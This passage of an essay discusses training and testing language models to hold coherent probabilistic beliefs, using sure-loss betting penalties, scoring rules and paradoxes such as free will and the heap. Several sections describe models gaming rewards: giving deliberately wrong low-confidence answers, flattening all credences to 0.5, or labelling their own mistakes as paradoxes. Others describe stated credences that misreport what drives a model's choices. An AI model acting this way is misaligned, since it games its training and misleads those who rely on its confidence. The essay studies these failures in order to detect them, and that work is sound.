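Andrews and Sarkar used L to measure models, not to train them. For each share and date, they asked 15 models 14 questions about the probability that the share's return the next day would fall in various ranges. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an average sure loss of 0.002 per unit staked, compared with 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91).

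In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The last probability should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two, and the bettor makes a third of the difference.

Most of the irrelevant notes that Andrews and Sarkar added to the questions made GPT-OSS less coherent, including "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Asking all 14 questions in one conversation removed nearly all the incoherence, which is another reason to look for unwitting incoherence in separate conversations. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95 per cent of the answers were the same in all five attempts.

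They also asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet. The sure loss was still easy to calculate and came to between 0.007 and 0.008. Answers to philosophical questions can't be checked either, and nobody expects that to change in ten years. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using L as a reward over whole groups of answers, but haven't tried it.

Dragonevskiy tried a version of this. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on yes/no questions about facts, and in half the runs he added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model. The bettor could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats (a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English). On new statements, the model's typical guaranteed loss on negations was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it.

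In two of the four penalised runs, however, the model became coherent by giving credences that no longer matched the truth, and it did no better than guessing on questions that needed a chain of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found that this could happen in two ways: either every credence settled at 0.5, or the credences became extreme and mutually consistent but inaccurate.

He then added a proper scoring rule on statements whose truth he knew. Over ten runs, the typical sure loss on negations was 0.0015 with the penalty and 0.282 without it, and factual accuracy was slightly higher (84.8 per cent against 83.2). Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The scoring rule alone reduced the loss on negations but did not improve agreement between formats, so the betting penalty contributed to the improvement. With a version of the model about five times larger, one run in four collapsed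 again, though a few trials with different settings avoided this.

The paper has one author and no peer review, and the trained models were small. Dragonevskiy read the credences from the probabilities of each answer's first word, a method that went wrong three times during the project. Of the paper's results, the collapse without a scoring rule should still worry philosophers most, because beliefs about free will would have to be trained without one.

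His account of where incoherence comes from also fits philosophy well. Suppose that, in the training data, believers in free will write 70 per cent of the informal texts and 30 per cent of the academic ones, and non-believers write the rest. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give free will a probability of 0.7 when a question sounds informal and 0.3 when it sounds academic. A bettor can buy at 0.3, sell at 0.7 and profit whether or not free will exists. More data won't remove the inconsistency, because the model already predicts the texts correctly.

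### Rewarding honest confidence

A truth score has to reward correct answers as well as accurate confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show how a proper scoring rule can favour wrong answers when the model also chooses the answer. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If a model's best answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and it states 60 per cent confidence, its expected reward is −0.24. If it gives an answer that is almost certainly wrong, with confidence close to zero, its expected reward is almost 0, which is higher. Tan and colleagues observed models exploiting this kind of reward on practical datasets.

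The repair is to add a point for a correct answer. With a stated confidence of c, the model then receives

- 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is correct, and
- −c² if it is wrong.

The honest 60 per cent answer now scores 0.36 on average, while a deliberate mistake still scores at most 0. In general, a model with credence p in its answer has an expected score of p², so finding better answers and being honest about them both raise that score.

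*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula from tests that let a model decline to answer. Each test sets a confidence level above which answering has a higher expected reward than declining, and the formula is the average reward over all possible levels. A model trained this way can state its confidence without adjusting for how cautious a particular user is, and the user decides whether that confidence is high enough.

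All of these schemes need an answer key. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for example, trains on questions paired with correct answers. A builder could take some of the key from philosophy, which has many questions with checkable answers, such as whether an argument is valid, whether three claims can be true together, or whether Kant wrote a given passage. Scoring confidence on these questions discourages the model from letting every credence drift to 0.5. Nobody knows whether a model that is honest about validity will also be honest about free will, and nobody can test this by checking its answers about free will.

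### When "unresolved" is an acceptable answer

The sure-loss penalty still assumes classical logic, because whoever builds it chooses the list of possible situations. In the short version of the heap argument, someone who is 99 per cent sure about each end of the series can avoid the penalty only by giving a credence of at most 0.02 to the claim that a single grain never makes a difference. The liar sentence's instance of the truth principle must get a credence of 0. Many philosophers would reject those numbers for reasons they could explain, and the penalty would push a model to disagree with them.

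Andrews notes that the choice of axioms matters and that weaker ones permit more behaviour. The builder could add a situation in which the liar sentence is both true and false, but that builds in Priest's view instead. A more neutral option is to let the model answer "unresolved" without a penalty, provided that it does four things:

1. It states the claims that conflict.
2. It derives the contradiction from them.
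3. It gives a credence to each way out, including "none of these".
4. It doesn't go on to accept conclusions that follow only because the claims are inconsistent.

For the heap, the model might give 0.3 to a hidden boundary, 0.3 to supervaluationism, 0.15 to degrees of truth, 0.1 to a weaker logic, 0.02 to there being no heaps and 0.13 to none of these. These are credences about which theory is right, so they should add up to 1, and the sure-loss penalty can apply to them as usual. The first two theories make the general claim about grains false, so a model that gives them 0.6 in total should give that claim at most 0.4. This limit is far above the 0.02 for there being no heaps only because the model isn't certain that classical logic applies to heaps.

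Testing the fourth requirement takes carefully worded questions. If an examiner asks whether "the moon is made of cheese" follows from a set of inconsistent claims, a classical logician will correctly say yes. The examiner should instead ask whether the moon is made of cheese. Questions closer to the puzzle will probably reveal more. A model that leaves the heap paradox unresolved should still call 1,000 grains a heap, and one that leaves the liar paradox unresolved should still object when a witness says that he both was and wasn't at home.

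An "unresolved" answer that meets all four conditions should score the same as a coherent resolution. If it scored higher, the model would have a reason to call every question unresolved. If the answer fails any condition, the examiner applies the sure-loss penalty as usual. A program can check the derivation in simple cases, but a judge has to decide whether the ways out are real. If the judge is a language model that compares two answers in both orders, the builder can count a preference that changes with the order as a tie, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did.

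Dragonevskiy, following Peter Walley's 1991 work, proposes intervals as another way to express ignorance. A model could give each free will claim "between 0.6 and 0.9". Intervals pass if at least one coherent set of credences fits inside them, and these pass because 0.6 for each claim is coherent. Intervals of 0.8 to 0.95 fail, because even at the bottom of the range the doubts add up to only 0.6. But an interval from 0 to 1 always passes. Dragonevskiy conjectures that opposing penalties for vagueness and false precision would lead to intervals of the right width. He hasn't tested this in a language model, and asking for credences in the ways out demands more of the model in any case.

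### Four groups of test questions

A model that has learned this procedure properly should treat different inconsistent sets differently. To test it, the examiner needs examples in which the right treatment is fairly clear:

| Group | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted contradictions | An essay says that no fish feels pain, and later that the trout was in pain | Point out the conflict and withdraw or weaken a claim |
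| Solved puzzles | A town dentist treats all and only the town's dentists who don't treat themselves | Say that no such dentist exists |
| Preface and lottery sets | A hundred answers, and whether all the others are correct | Keep the answers and admit that some are probably wrong |
| Open paradoxes | Free will, the heap, the liar | Give coherent credences, or answer "unresolved" in full |

The dentist puzzle is the barber paradox with the job changed, so that the model can't just recall the usual answer. Potash similarly replaced every name in some of his questions with an invented one. He also kept only questions with correct probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, since credences near 0 or 1 tend to be coherent whatever the model does. For the same reason, the examiner should include at least some claims that are uncertain.

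The groups need to look alike on the surface, or the model could sort them by length. A hundred answers with a planted contradiction are a good match for a hundred without one. The dentist example can be paired with a liar sentence of about the same length, as Bae paired circular problems with ones that had the loop removed.

The examiner should report the four results separately, because opposite faults cancel out in an average. A model that calls too many things paradoxes, like the one in Lee's experiment, would do very well on open paradoxes and badly on planted contradictions.

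If a model fails 10 per cent of the 100 questions in a group, the margin of error on that rate is about 6 points either way, so the test can detect large changes after training but would miss smaller ones.

### Measuring premature resolution and misreporting

To measure premature resolution, the examiner can compare how far training moved a model's credences with the smallest change that would have made them coherent. Suppose the model starts with credences of 0.8 in determinism, 0.7 in incompatibilism and 0.9 in freedom. These claims can't all be true, so its doubts must add up to at least 1. They add up to only 0.6, and lowering each credence by about 0.13 makes up the difference. The score is the largest drop in any one credence, minus 0.13.

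If training lowers the log-odds of each claim separately to reduce the sure loss, the credences end up as follows:

| Claim | Before | Even repair | After training on the sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Incompatibilism | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Freedom | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Credence in incompatibilism fell by 0.21, so the premature resolution score is 0.08. If training had left the other two claims alone and cut incompatibilism to 0.3, the credences would also be coherent, but the score would be 0.27. The sure-loss penalty therefore still favours the claims that the model was initially most confident in. But it stops changing the credences once they are coherent, whereas the penalty on verdicts cut incompatibilism from 70 per cent to 5 per cent. Both results come from simplified calculations.

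A model with a high score may still have given up a claim because it found a good argument. To check, the examiner can read the model's reasons and train several copies that start with different habits. If all the copies give up the same claim for the same reason, that is some evidence that an argument persuaded them. If each copy gives up whichever claim it was least confident in at the start, the penalty caused the change.

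Detecting misreporting requires comparing a model's credences with its choices. The equivalent decisions that Smolin and Wilder used, with thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33 per cent, would also work for philosophy if the event were defined as a claim being false.

Suppose a model's stated credence in free will falls from 0.90 to 0.67 during training, while the credence inferred from its choices falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. The misreporting score is the difference between the two changes, 0.21. Nobody can settle a bet about free will, so the examiner would have to ask the model to imagine an oracle that will announce the answer. Models may treat imaginary bets differently from real decisions.

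In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide two tests of whether stated credences explain a model's decisions. They asked for credences and decisions in separate conversations so that the stated credence could not influence the decision. The first test checks whether the decisions help predict the truth even after accounting for the stated credences, which would suggest that those credences leave out information the model uses. This test requires the true answers, which they had for their medical cases. The second test checks whether higher credences lead the model towards choices that make more sense if the claim is true. It doesn't require the true answers, so it would work for free will. In the medical cases, the stated credences left out some of the information behind the decisions, but not much in the strongest models.

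### Stability as a further check

A claim may seem well supported until the model considers it together with its other beliefs. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure this with a simplified version of Leitgeb's theory. For each belief, they check whether it would stay above the threshold if a statement that the model doesn't reject were true, and they repeat this for each such statement. The stability score is the proportion of statements for which it would.

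This score could help distinguish the preface and lottery from an open paradox. With a belief threshold of 0.6, the model with credences of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 believes all three claims. Its doubts add up to exactly 1, so it must think that exactly one of the claims is false. If it assumes that we are free, its credence in incompatibilism falls to 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Assuming any one of the claims lowers its credence in each of the others below 0.6. In the lottery, by contrast, learning that ticket 2 has lost leaves the chance that ticket 1 will lose at about 0.999. An author's belief in one of her 300 claims also barely changes if she assumes that the book contains a mistake.

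Dies and colleagues estimated the scores from the internal activity of 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a classifier to sort statements into true, false and neither, and treated "neither" as suspended belief. To test whether the scores predicted behaviour, they paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged each belief three times in conversation. On average, the model's confidence in the less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain in only 11 of those 30.

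They advise against using stability as a score to optimise, since a false belief that no evidence can shift is perfectly stable. In the free will example, training for stability would also push the coherent but undecided model to pick a side, because each of its claims has a stability of zero when measured against the other two. An examiner could use the score afterwards to choose which answers to reread.

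The researchers trained the classifier's "neither" category on statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A model may represent a city that never appeared in its training data quite differently from a philosophical question that appeared there with many arguments. A "neither" result on a puzzle therefore might not show that the model treats the puzzle as unresolved, and the classifier would need new examples before anyone used it on philosophy.

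A model is also incoherent if it can expect its own credence to rise or fall. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that a bettor can then take up to D/(1 + D) of the model's starting wealth, where D is the difference between its current prediction and the expected later one. A model that gives free will a credence of 0.6, but predictably averages 0.7 after reading more, could lose about 9 per cent. This test would detect a model that backs down every time a user objects, because the change is predictable. The paper stresses that neither prediction has to be inaccurate.

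### How a model could pass without reasoning well

A model could learn to call its own mistakes paradoxes. If it wrote that no fish feels pain and that the trout was in pain, it could list both claims, derive the contradiction and divide its credence between rival theories of fish pain. That would technically meet the conditions for "unresolved". The planted contradictions should reveal this habit, but only if the examiner keeps writing new ones. Another safeguard is to accept "unresolved" only when the model can support each claim without relying on the others. This will exclude the trout case, but it won't settle disputes about puzzles that some philosophers consider solved.

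A simpler trick is to lower every credence. If the model gives each of the three free will claims a credence of 0.5, its doubts add up to 1.5 and its sure loss is zero. Dragonevskiy measures how informative a credence is on a scale from 0 (a credence of 0.5) to 1 (complete certainty). A credence of 0.7 scores about 0.12 and one of 0.9 about 0.53. If training lowers this score on questions with known answers, the model has probably become evasive. If the score falls only on free will, the model may have become more honest, and the examiner would have to check whether its choices changed too.

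The same measure also detects the opposite problem, near-certain answers that may be wrong even though they agree with one another. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, before he had trained it, the larger Qwen model was nearly certain of almost all its answers and showed almost no incoherence on most kinds of question.

The lack of an answer key remains a problem, because coherent credences can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent. Dragonevskiy uses the example of a coherent flat-earther and adds that knowledge can enter only through the questions with known answers.

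Agreement between several models may be an unreliable replacement. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and methods that look for errors through inconsistency did worse than chance at finding them. In philosophy, models could also share an error because they were trained on the same texts. If five models trained on much the same books all reject incompatibilism, their agreement is better evidence of the views in those books than evidence that incompatibilism is false.
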